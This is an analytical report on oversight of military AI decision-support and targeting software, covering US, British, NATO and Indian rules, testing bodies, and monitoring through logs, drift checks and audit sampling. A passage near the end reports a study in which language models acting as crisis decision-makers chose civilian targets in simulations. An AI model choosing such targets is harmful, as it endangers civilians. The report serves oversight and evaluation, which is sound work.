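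NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This would be a sound basis for a rule on withdrawing systems, but someone would have to specify when action is needed. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, and bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

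The published text has no equivalent of NSM-25's restriction on estimating civilian casualties, and it does not require an impact assessment or a record of what a system recommended. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

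That criticism may be premature, because NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. It gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. The governance policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules require impact assessments and pre-deployment testing for high-impact AI. A policy that follows them closely could therefore restore much of the old framework. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the limits may be secret.

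NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows waivers of up to a year, and agency heads must report each one in writing within 30 days. It sets no comparable limit on exceptions to testing.

### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

NSPM-11 ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known to outsiders. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it.

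The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain its reasons, so Congress should find out before the public does. NSPM-11 also calls for an annual review of the directive. This makes sense for fast-changing technology, but it gives each defence secretary a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

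### What did Congress write into law for 2026?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy. Congress passes one nearly every year, so members use it for rules that might never pass by themselves. The act for fiscal year 2026 has three relevant provisions, which Basumallik and colleagues analyse in detail.

Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also create a process for reviewing and approving individual use cases, and set the level of assessment according to the risk of the final use. This is the right approach for decision support because it applies whether or not the software is part of a weapon.

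However, Congress left the standards to the Pentagon. The act doesn't specify how accurate a system must be or define "governance structures", so the department could comply fully and still set weak standards.

The timetable is also slow. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major systems. A model that entered service in August 2026 could be in use for 17 months before the Pentagon had to assess it under the framework, though it might go through other tests in the meantime.

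A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. The Maven Smart System is far above the threshold. A program that 40 analysts use to choose targets for special forces would fall below it, even if every recommendation concerned a person's life. The number of users is easy for administrators to count but is a poor measure of danger. Basumallik and colleagues likewise worry that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people.

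Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, with guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends that December. The law requires it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June no public material showed whether it had done so.

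Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The unclassified notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. This is an improvement on a waiver that only the Pentagon knows about. But the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, and Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing that gap. Decision-support software that never needed the senior review won't need a waiver either, so Congress won't learn about it through these notices.

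### What would the 2027 drafts add?

In June 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers approved drafts of the next NDAA. The Senate committee's draft is more demanding, although the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Liang, the draft would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law and try to define it. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or terminate its action. Systems would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

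The text would also write the existing senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

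Large parts of this text come from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that shows how such rules might work for decision support. Its design requirements apply to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability". A targeting program would therefore have to give operators enough information to understand its logic, and store the target data and the operators' actions for later review.

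Kelly's bill is less strict than it first appears. The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design". Its strongest safeguard, certification by the director of operational testing, covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Certification includes an independent team that tries to fool the system and new tests after any significant software update. A program that proposes targets to an analyst would have to keep records, but it could enter service without certification.

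The House approach gives the Pentagon more freedom but refers to decision support more explicitly. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the version a subcommittee released in May, would give the department a year to update its policies. The updated policies would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The examples include target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). Under this wording, whether the policies cover the Maven Smart System would not depend on whether it is a weapon.

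The updated policies would need risk categories, approval requirements, override mechanisms, auditability, testing and periodic review. They would also need special safeguards for systems in temporary or conditional use, and procedures for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its software or data. The Pentagon would decide what each requirement means, so one defence secretary might require a complete log of every recommendation and another might accept a monthly summary. The version that Basumallik and colleagues describe also includes procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

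Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to tell Congress twice a year which systems and uses it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Those reports would give Congress its first regular view of how the Pentagon makes decisions about software that only advises. The Pentagon would not have to suspend any systems or uses while it wrote the new policies.

Section 1512 of the same House draft would also set a goal of putting AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It preserves existing testing requirements and calls for a registry of versions and performance. Thirty days may be enough for security checks on an office assistant, but it is very little time to learn how a new model performs when analysts use it to find targets in an unfamiliar city. Approval of a platform should therefore not count as approval for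 targeting.

The two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each released a version on 8 December 2026 and that differences remained, although Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, called the House release the final version. In that release, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the research and testing title has sections on the leadership of the operational test office and on an alternative pathway for testing. Neither heading suggests a general rule on human judgment, but the drafters would more naturally have put such a rule elsewhere in the bill. It is still unclear how much of the summer's language on AI and autonomous weapons will become law. The Senate's rules on termination and records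 and the House's rules on decision support remain proposals until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

### How do other countries' rules differ?

Britain has a single policy for all military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers decision support as well as robotic and autonomous systems. It turns five ethical principles into instructions for the people who buy, build and use AI. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

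Under British policy, defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. A British team buying a targeting program therefore has to consider its risks even if everyone agrees that it isn't a weapon, whereas an American team might conclude that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply. But the British policy is also internal, so the ministry that wrote and applies it can change it without a vote in Parliament.

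In October 2021, the NATO allies, including the United States, agreed on six principles for the use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability means that each application should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

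These two principles cover permitted uses, tests and withdrawal for military AI, including decision support. They don't specify an approving official, a pass mark or a procedure for waivers, because NATO leaves much of that to its members. Two allies could therefore endorse the same six principles but do very different amounts of testing before adopting the same program.

India has focused on evaluation. In October 2024 its Chief of Defence Staff launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and it gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system before adoption. None of the principles is specifically about human responsibility, which Britain and NATO both list separately, so a system could score well on all five even if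 it is unclear which officer is accountable for using it.

### Do strict rules cost too much time?

The case for lighter rules rests on competition with rivals. In NSPM-11, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. Delay can be dangerous. If a better program for spotting civilians near a target waits a year for approval, commanders spend that year using a worse one. AI models also improve so quickly that a model might be obsolete by the end of an 18-month review.

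The argument that safety rules slow the military down is weaker when each rule is considered separately. Software can log its version and recommendations automatically, so record keeping takes almost no time during an operation. Naming the official who approves a use, or writing down the error rate that would end it, might take a few meetings. Realistic testing can take months, so the conflict between speed and safety is hardest to avoid there. Even then, a short-term waiver can allow for a real emergency while keeping the testing requirement in all other cases.

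Competition also rewards software that works. A military that rushed out the program from the previous section would have a list of mostly civilians. If analysts trusted that list, the military would kill some of those civilians and waste munitions and intelligence on them. The civilians have no say in how much risk to accept for speed, which is a good reason not to leave that decision entirely to the people who want the software.

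Congress has taken something of a middle position. The 2026 act's security requirements for AI contractors direct the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of reducing risk against the drawback of slowing AI development. Given the language of the January strategy, Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will weigh them evenly, and they think Congress may have to be "dogged" in checking. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to write firmer limits into the 2027 act.

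Better evidence would help, since neither side can show how much delay each rule causes or how many errors it prevents. Section 1512 of the House draft would make the Pentagon measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy a model. The reports on restricted and suspended systems under section 1513 would give a rough idea of what problems the checks find. If Congress kept only section 1512, it would have figures on delay but no evidence of whether the checks were useful.

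## Which bodies inside the military should hold which powers?

A limit on wrong flags protects people only if one person is responsible for counting them and another has the power to act on the count. A military needs to assign six jobs before a decision-support system enters service.

The *owner* answers for one system from purchase to retirement, and is usually a programme manager at first and later the head of a unit that uses it. The *approving authority* decides whether units may use the system, for which purposes and where. The *independent tester* measures how the software and its users perform together, and reports to the approving authority without going through the owner. The *legal adviser* judges whether the planned use can comply with the law. An *ethics or risk board* considers what the tester and the legal adviser may miss, such as whether a lawful and accurate system will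 gradually lead analysts to stop thinking for themselves. The *keeper of the inventory* maintains a list of every system in use, with its version, owner and approved purposes, because nobody can test or withdraw a system they don't know about.

A small defence ministry could reasonably combine some of these jobs. Its lawyer might sit on the risk board, and the approver's staff might keep the inventory. But the owner should never also be the tester or the approver.

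### Why the owner should not certify the system

A programme manager's reputation depends on delivering on time, and the commander who asked for the software wants it before the next operation. If the software wrongly flags people, civilians bear the harm, perhaps months later, and investigators may never trace it to the software.

These incentives can distort a test even if the owner is honest. For example, the program that flags suspected fighters looks far better in a test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians than it would in the region where the ministry plans to use it. An owner with a deadline has a reason to prefer that test and can defend it as standard. The tester therefore needs the power to choose the test data as well as report the results.

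The objection to a separate tester is that the owner knows the system best, while an outsider may need months to learn it. Testers also have an incentive to be too cautious, since people will blame them for passing a dangerous tool but seldom for delaying a useful one. This is a good reason for the tester to supply evidence and leave the decision to an approver who is accountable for both kinds of mistake. Testers can save time by joining a project early, but they then have to avoid becoming part of the team they are judging.

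### The American testing office

The United States has had an independent tester for weapons since 1983, when Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that the reasons included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

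The director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a general who dislikes a finding can't easily suppress it. By law, the Pentagon cannot begin operational testing of a major weapon programme until the director approves the test plan, or move to full production until the director has reported on the results. But the director cannot forbid the Pentagon from buying a weapon that performed badly.

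The office is independent of the armed services that buy the weapons, but the defence secretary can still shrink it. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. It had filled 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts. The cyber team had 9 of its original 10, but the land warfare team had 5 of 19.

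The number of weapon programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the cuts did not cause the whole decline. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per authorised post to nearly four. Its staff told GAO they had to take on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract was interrupted.

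The office lost rank as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). More junior officials without supervisory authority replaced them, although the director is trying to upgrade the posts. Rank matters because part of a tester's job is telling senior officers that their programme has failed.

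Hegseth's memo called the functions he was removing redundant or not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he gave a broader justification for his changes to weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that troops may be in more danger waiting for equipment than using equipment with some faults. This could be right for some weapons, but somebody has to measure the faults to know which ones.

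The evidence that the cuts have done harm is limited. GAO concluded that they raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify any weapon that had. Much of its evidence came from the office's own staff, who know the work well but have an interest in a larger office. The Pentagon supplied only technical comments on the draft. As of May 2026, it had not given Congress an overdue report on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

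For decision support, the systems the office never examines may be a bigger problem than its staffing. As of February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for fielding new equipment, and its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid testing requirements. Targeting software that a unit buys as a data service might never enter a weapons programme. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would give the office new duties to test military AI, so Congress would also have to make sure the office had the staff to do the work. The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's legal duties.

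### The American AI office

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes the tasks of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which include assessing and monitoring systems, speeding up their adoption and reducing policy barriers. Careful testing can help adoption by persuading units to use a good tool, but these tasks conflict when a test shows that a tool isn't ready.

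The CDAO also lacked a settled definition of its job for its first two years. The Pentagon formed it in 2022 from four older organisations and ordered a directive defining its responsibilities by June of that year. The DoD Inspector General (2024), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated the office's work on AI strategy and policy and found that the directive was still a draft two years later (report DODIG-2025-039). More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four defunct organisations, and the drafts of the new directive and its companion instruction addressed only six of those documents. The CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about their responsibilities because they understood "digital infrastructure" differently.

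The DoD Inspector General recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy and finish the directive and instruction. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, and denied that the lack of a formally approved plan had affected its work. It then supplied a finished plan, which settled that recommendation. The directive has since taken effect. The inspector general had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI products but dropped that to focus on policy, so the evaluation does not show whether any particular system was safe.

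The head of the CDAO had reported directly to the deputy defence secretary since the end of 2021. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, had the head report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said in his memo that the move would speed up delivery by bringing research and deployment closer together. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led one of the CDAO's predecessors, thought the force would take it as a sign that AI "isn't a priority".

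Both sides were mainly arguing about how to adopt AI faster, but the move also affects oversight. An office further from the top has less influence over a military service that ignores its guidance. The under secretary for research and engineering is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, so one person now supervises the office that promotes AI and helps decide which autonomous weapons go ahead. Congress could reverse the move. It reversed a similar one for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, after officials reportedly complained that reporting to the same under secretary had reduced the unit's influence.

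### What the AI office has managed to do

In 2022 the Pentagon divided its plan for Responsible AI into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and appointing a lead official in each part of the department. The CDAO supplies guidance and policy, while the services and agencies carry out most of the work. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

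The Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to help all these organisations solve common problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the gap made it harder for the Joint Staff to coordinate its part of the 2022 plan and for the Air Force to learn from other services while it was designing its own oversight. The council still has no charter that sets out its responsibilities or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

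The Responsible AI Division has also been short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials said the true number was probably higher. The count does not show how many influence decisions to use force. Most federal agencies must keep and publish an inventory of their AI uses, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is exempt. GAO's auditors had to work from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The people responsible for oversight need a complete inventory of targeting software,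 though parts of it would also have to be secret.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. But four had not identified the operational risks of the system they described, and four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common these problems are among at least 378 AI uses.

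GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email, but it may not act quickly. In August 2024 it produced a plan in response to an earlier recommendation about identifying its AI workforce, but by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. If the charter only set roles and meeting dates, the council would remain a place for discussion, and it would still need someone with the authority to act when a service refuses to fix a problem.

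### Britain's approvers and advisers

In Britain, riskier military uses of AI need approval from more senior officials or bodies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, requires every use of AI to have an ethical risk rating. A service or agency can itself approve uses with minor or moderate risks. Uses with major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Those with the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

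The weak point of this system is that the rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For example, a team might plan to have analysts check every name its program flags. If the team assumes the analysts will catch nearly all the mistakes, the rating falls and a more junior person can approve the program. An independent tester should check that assumption before anyone uses it to choose the approver.

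The ministry has also named a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each of 17 organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force. These officers set up processes and training, and each year they submit a statement, with auditable evidence, on whether their organisation follows the policy. Parliament or an inspector therefore knows whom to ask. But according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers do not develop, test or certify systems. They can also delegate much of their work, and they are senior leaders of the organisations that want the software. The ministry used their statements, which are largely the organisations' assessment of themselves, to conclude that its oversight matched its level of AI activity. In the same statements, the officers identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem.

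The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, founded in 2021, includes outsiders such as academics, a senior engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and the director of the campaign group Article 36. The panel helped write the ministry's ethical principles and has reviewed draft policies and case studies. According to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel discussed decision support in targeting in December 2025, and participants raised the need to trace how several AI systems had contributed to a series of small decisions. It was the panel's first meeting in ten months, and members asked to meet more often. The ministry had not confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

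### NATO's review board

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each member country nominates someone to it, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) describes it as a forum for the allies that helps put the alliance's six principles into practice. The board's first task was to develop a certification standard for AI projects, including quality controls. NATO (2023) expected the standard to be complete by the end of that year.

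Britain's panel criticises a single ministry from outside, while NATO's board helps governments agree on common methods. A common standard could have more practical effect than the panel's advice if defence ministries refused to buy software that failed it, but each ministry would make that choice itself. The table compares these bodies' formal powers, as far as public documents show them.

| Body | What it can block | What it can only advise on |
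|---|---|---|
| US operational test director | Testing of a major weapon programme without an approved plan, and full production before the director reports | Whether to buy or use the weapon |
| US Responsible AI Working Council | Nothing | Shared problems and good practice |
| British approvers under JSP 936 | AI projects at their level of risk | Projects that need a more senior approver |
| British Responsible AI Senior Officers | Nothing through this role alone | How their organisation manages AI risks |
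| British ethics panel | Nothing | Principles, policies and case studies |
| NATO review board | No purchase by a member country | Standards and methods |

There is a case for keeping ethics boards advisory. Their members don't answer for a country's defence, and a panel that meets once in ten months could hold up every project if each one needed its consent. But an approver can ignore advice without consequence. As a compromise, the board could formally object to a high-risk use, and the approver could go ahead only after giving written reasons and sending the objection to a minister. The ministry would then have to show the board its actual projects and convene it regularly.

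### How independent are military lawyers?

Military lawyers may review a system before the military adopts it and then advise the commanders who use it. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but it does not require the advisers to be independent. A lawyer on a commander's staff may depend on that commander for a good performance report, and may hesitate to object to software the commander has championed.

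American law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top uniformed lawyers or of the lawyers assigned to units. But it does not guarantee that the top lawyers will keep their posts. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Lower-ranking lawyers could still give unwelcome advice, but they had a new reason to worry about the consequences.

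With decision-support software, a lawyer also needs independence from the system. If the lawyer sees only the ranking, confidence score and harm estimate that the analyst saw, even a fearless lawyer can do little more than check that the paperwork is consistent. The lawyer needs the underlying evidence, the test results and enough time to read them. British policy requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of an AI project, when it is fairly easy to change what the software will record and display.

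A lawyer's objection should have different effects before a system is adopted and during an operation. Before adoption there is usually time to resolve a dispute, so an adverse legal review should block the system until a more senior authority has answered it in writing. During an operation, the commander must remain responsible for the strike. If a lawyer had to approve each strike, the commander might treat the lawyer's approval as a substitute for judgement. The lawyer should instead be able to take a serious disagreement to a senior lawyer outside that commander's control, and to record the objection where later investigators can find it.

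## How can monitoring detect that an algorithm is causing harm?

To find out whether software is harming people, a military has to compare the software's recommendations with what was true. This is difficult in war because the man the software flagged may be dead, the building may stand in territory the military doesn't control, and the analyst who approved the target has moved on to the next target. A military needs several kinds of monitoring, since each misses errors that another might catch.

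Suppose the program that flags suspected fighters from phone and movement data has passed its reviews and entered service.

### What can the operator catch?

The analyst who checks each flag has the best chance of stopping an error before it hurts anyone. A careful analyst might notice that a flagged man is a bus driver whose route passes a militant checkpoint. But an analyst who sees 30 flags a day is unlikely to notice that bus drivers account for a tenth of all flags in the region. The analyst also can't catch the people the program fails to flag, since they never appear on the screen.

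Software also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a US Army corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

Their own experiment tested whether future officers catch a machine's mistakes. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an identical survey of the public that two of the researchers ran in nine countries in 2022.

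Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

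The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

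The estimated rates when the advice was wrong are the most useful figures, because correct advice can't mislead anyone. They still understate the problem, since participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no right answer to abandon. The rate among participants who started with the right answer must have been higher.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in it and skill in the practice rounds, and none of those factors predicted who would be misled. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. A 12-minute survey is also very different from a night shift with hundreds of flags, and the design could not test whether people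 miss a danger when the software gives no warning.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, but whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference. Relying more on a tested source is sensible if the label is true. In the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a ministry that describes a poorly tested program as "tested" could mislead even its more careful analysts.

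A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If that holds for targeting software, analysts will get worse at catching the software's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. A ministry therefore can't assume that a human check that worked well in the first month will keep working.

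People can also reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The experiment provides less evidence about this kind of error. It classed about 45% of the easier AI rounds in both groups as rejections of correct advice, but that figure appears to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start, because the experiment counted people as following advice only if they switched.

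A ministry can test its analysts by planting a few incorrect flags in their queue. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If analysts catch 45 of 50 planted flags in January but only 30 of 50 in June, they have probably begun to trust the program too much. The ministry must make sure that no planted flag can reach the people who plan strikes.

### What should the logs record?

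The log should show the program's version, the data, the recommendation and the analyst's decision, along with what was on the analyst's screen, which evidence the analyst opened, how long the decision took and the reasons for it. The log must include rejected recommendations, because the rate at which analysts disagree with the program can't be calculated without them. Each entry also needs a reference number that is kept in the target's records through to any strike, or investigators won't be able to connect a death with the recommendation that preceded it.

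Supervisors can use logs of analysts' decisions to find weak checking. If analysts approve 99.5% of flags after a median of 20 seconds, they may be approving them with little scrutiny, or the program may be very accurate. Supervisors can't tell which from the log alone, because it records what analysts decided but not whether the flagged person was a fighter.

The log would be much more informative if, in a random sample of cases, the analyst recorded a judgement before seeing the program's, as participants did in the West Point experiment. Suppose investigators later establish the truth in 1,000 such cases and find that the program corrected 60 mistaken analysts and misled 25 who had been right. The ministry would then know that the program helps on balance but also causes errors, roughly how many, and which cases to study. Recording the first judgement takes extra time in each sampled case,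 so the method may not suit urgent decisions.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would allow AI that supports lethal targeting to be approved only if it has logs and continuous monitoring after deployment. The logs would have to be good enough for investigations and after-action reviews. But the bill requires these steps only "as appropriate to the application", so the Pentagon could decide that a summary is enough.

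### Do the program's predictions come true?

If the program assigns 85% confidence to each of 100 targets, about 85 of them should be correct. If investigators find that only 70 were, the gap is too large to blame on chance, and analysts have been relying on inflated confidence figures. Monitors can check a collateral damage tool in a similar way, by comparing the total civilian deaths it predicted over many strikes with the total that occurred. They need many strikes because even a good estimate can be wrong in a single case.

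The comparison depends on information about outcomes, which is often poor. The military learns most about the people it attacked or captured, and much less about those analysts rejected or the program never flagged. Its records may also be circular. If a unit records every adult man killed in a strike as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the program will appear accurate because the unit has assumed the program's label was correct. Monitors therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the program, such as interviews, captured documents or hospital records.

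While they wait for that evidence, monitors can look for drift, a change in the data that makes earlier test results unreliable. Suppose bombing forces thousands of families to leave home and sleep somewhere new every few nights. Their phones now move much as fighters' phones did in the training data, and the share of people the program flags rises from 4% to 8%. A technician can detect the change within days by comparing new data with the test data, without knowing who is a fighter.

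A drift alarm can go off because more fighters have arrived, so it does not show that errors have increased. Errors can also increase without setting off an alarm. If an armed group abandons a warehouse and a charity moves in, the same number of phones may still gather there each night, so the inputs look normal even though they no longer indicate fighters.

The fixed tests that technicians rerun after each update are harder to write for a language model that proposes courses of action, because there is rarely one right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a test for such models built from two targeting rules and some measures of harm. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, acted as decision-makers in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and scored the civilian casualties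 their choices would cause.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty score rose during the crises, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look safer than they were.

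These rates are weak evidence about the software that militaries use now. Drinkall tested unmodified public models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the tested models chose actions themselves, whereas a decision-support system would propose actions to a person. The method will stay useful for longer than the results, because a ministry could run the same long scenarios on every new version of its software and investigate any rise in the number of civilian targets.

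### How much does a clean audit prove?

Auditors can't investigate every target, so they take a sample. If they investigate 300 randomly chosen approved targets using independent evidence and find no errors, that doesn't prove the error rate is close to zero.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors want the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

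*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If auditors find no mistakes in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/300, or 1%. If analysts approve 20,000 targets a year, up to about 200 of them could still be mistaken. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditors would need to find no mistakes in 3,000 cases. At ten hours per case, that review would take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people.

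The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that errors occur independently and that auditors recognise every error they examine. If auditors miss half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 2%. The limit also applies only to the sample as a whole. If 15 of the 300 targets were in one city, the auditors can rule out only error rates above about 18% there. If the vendor replaces the program every week, an audit of 30 cases a week leaves a limit of nearly 10% for each version, unless the auditors can show that the updates made no difference.

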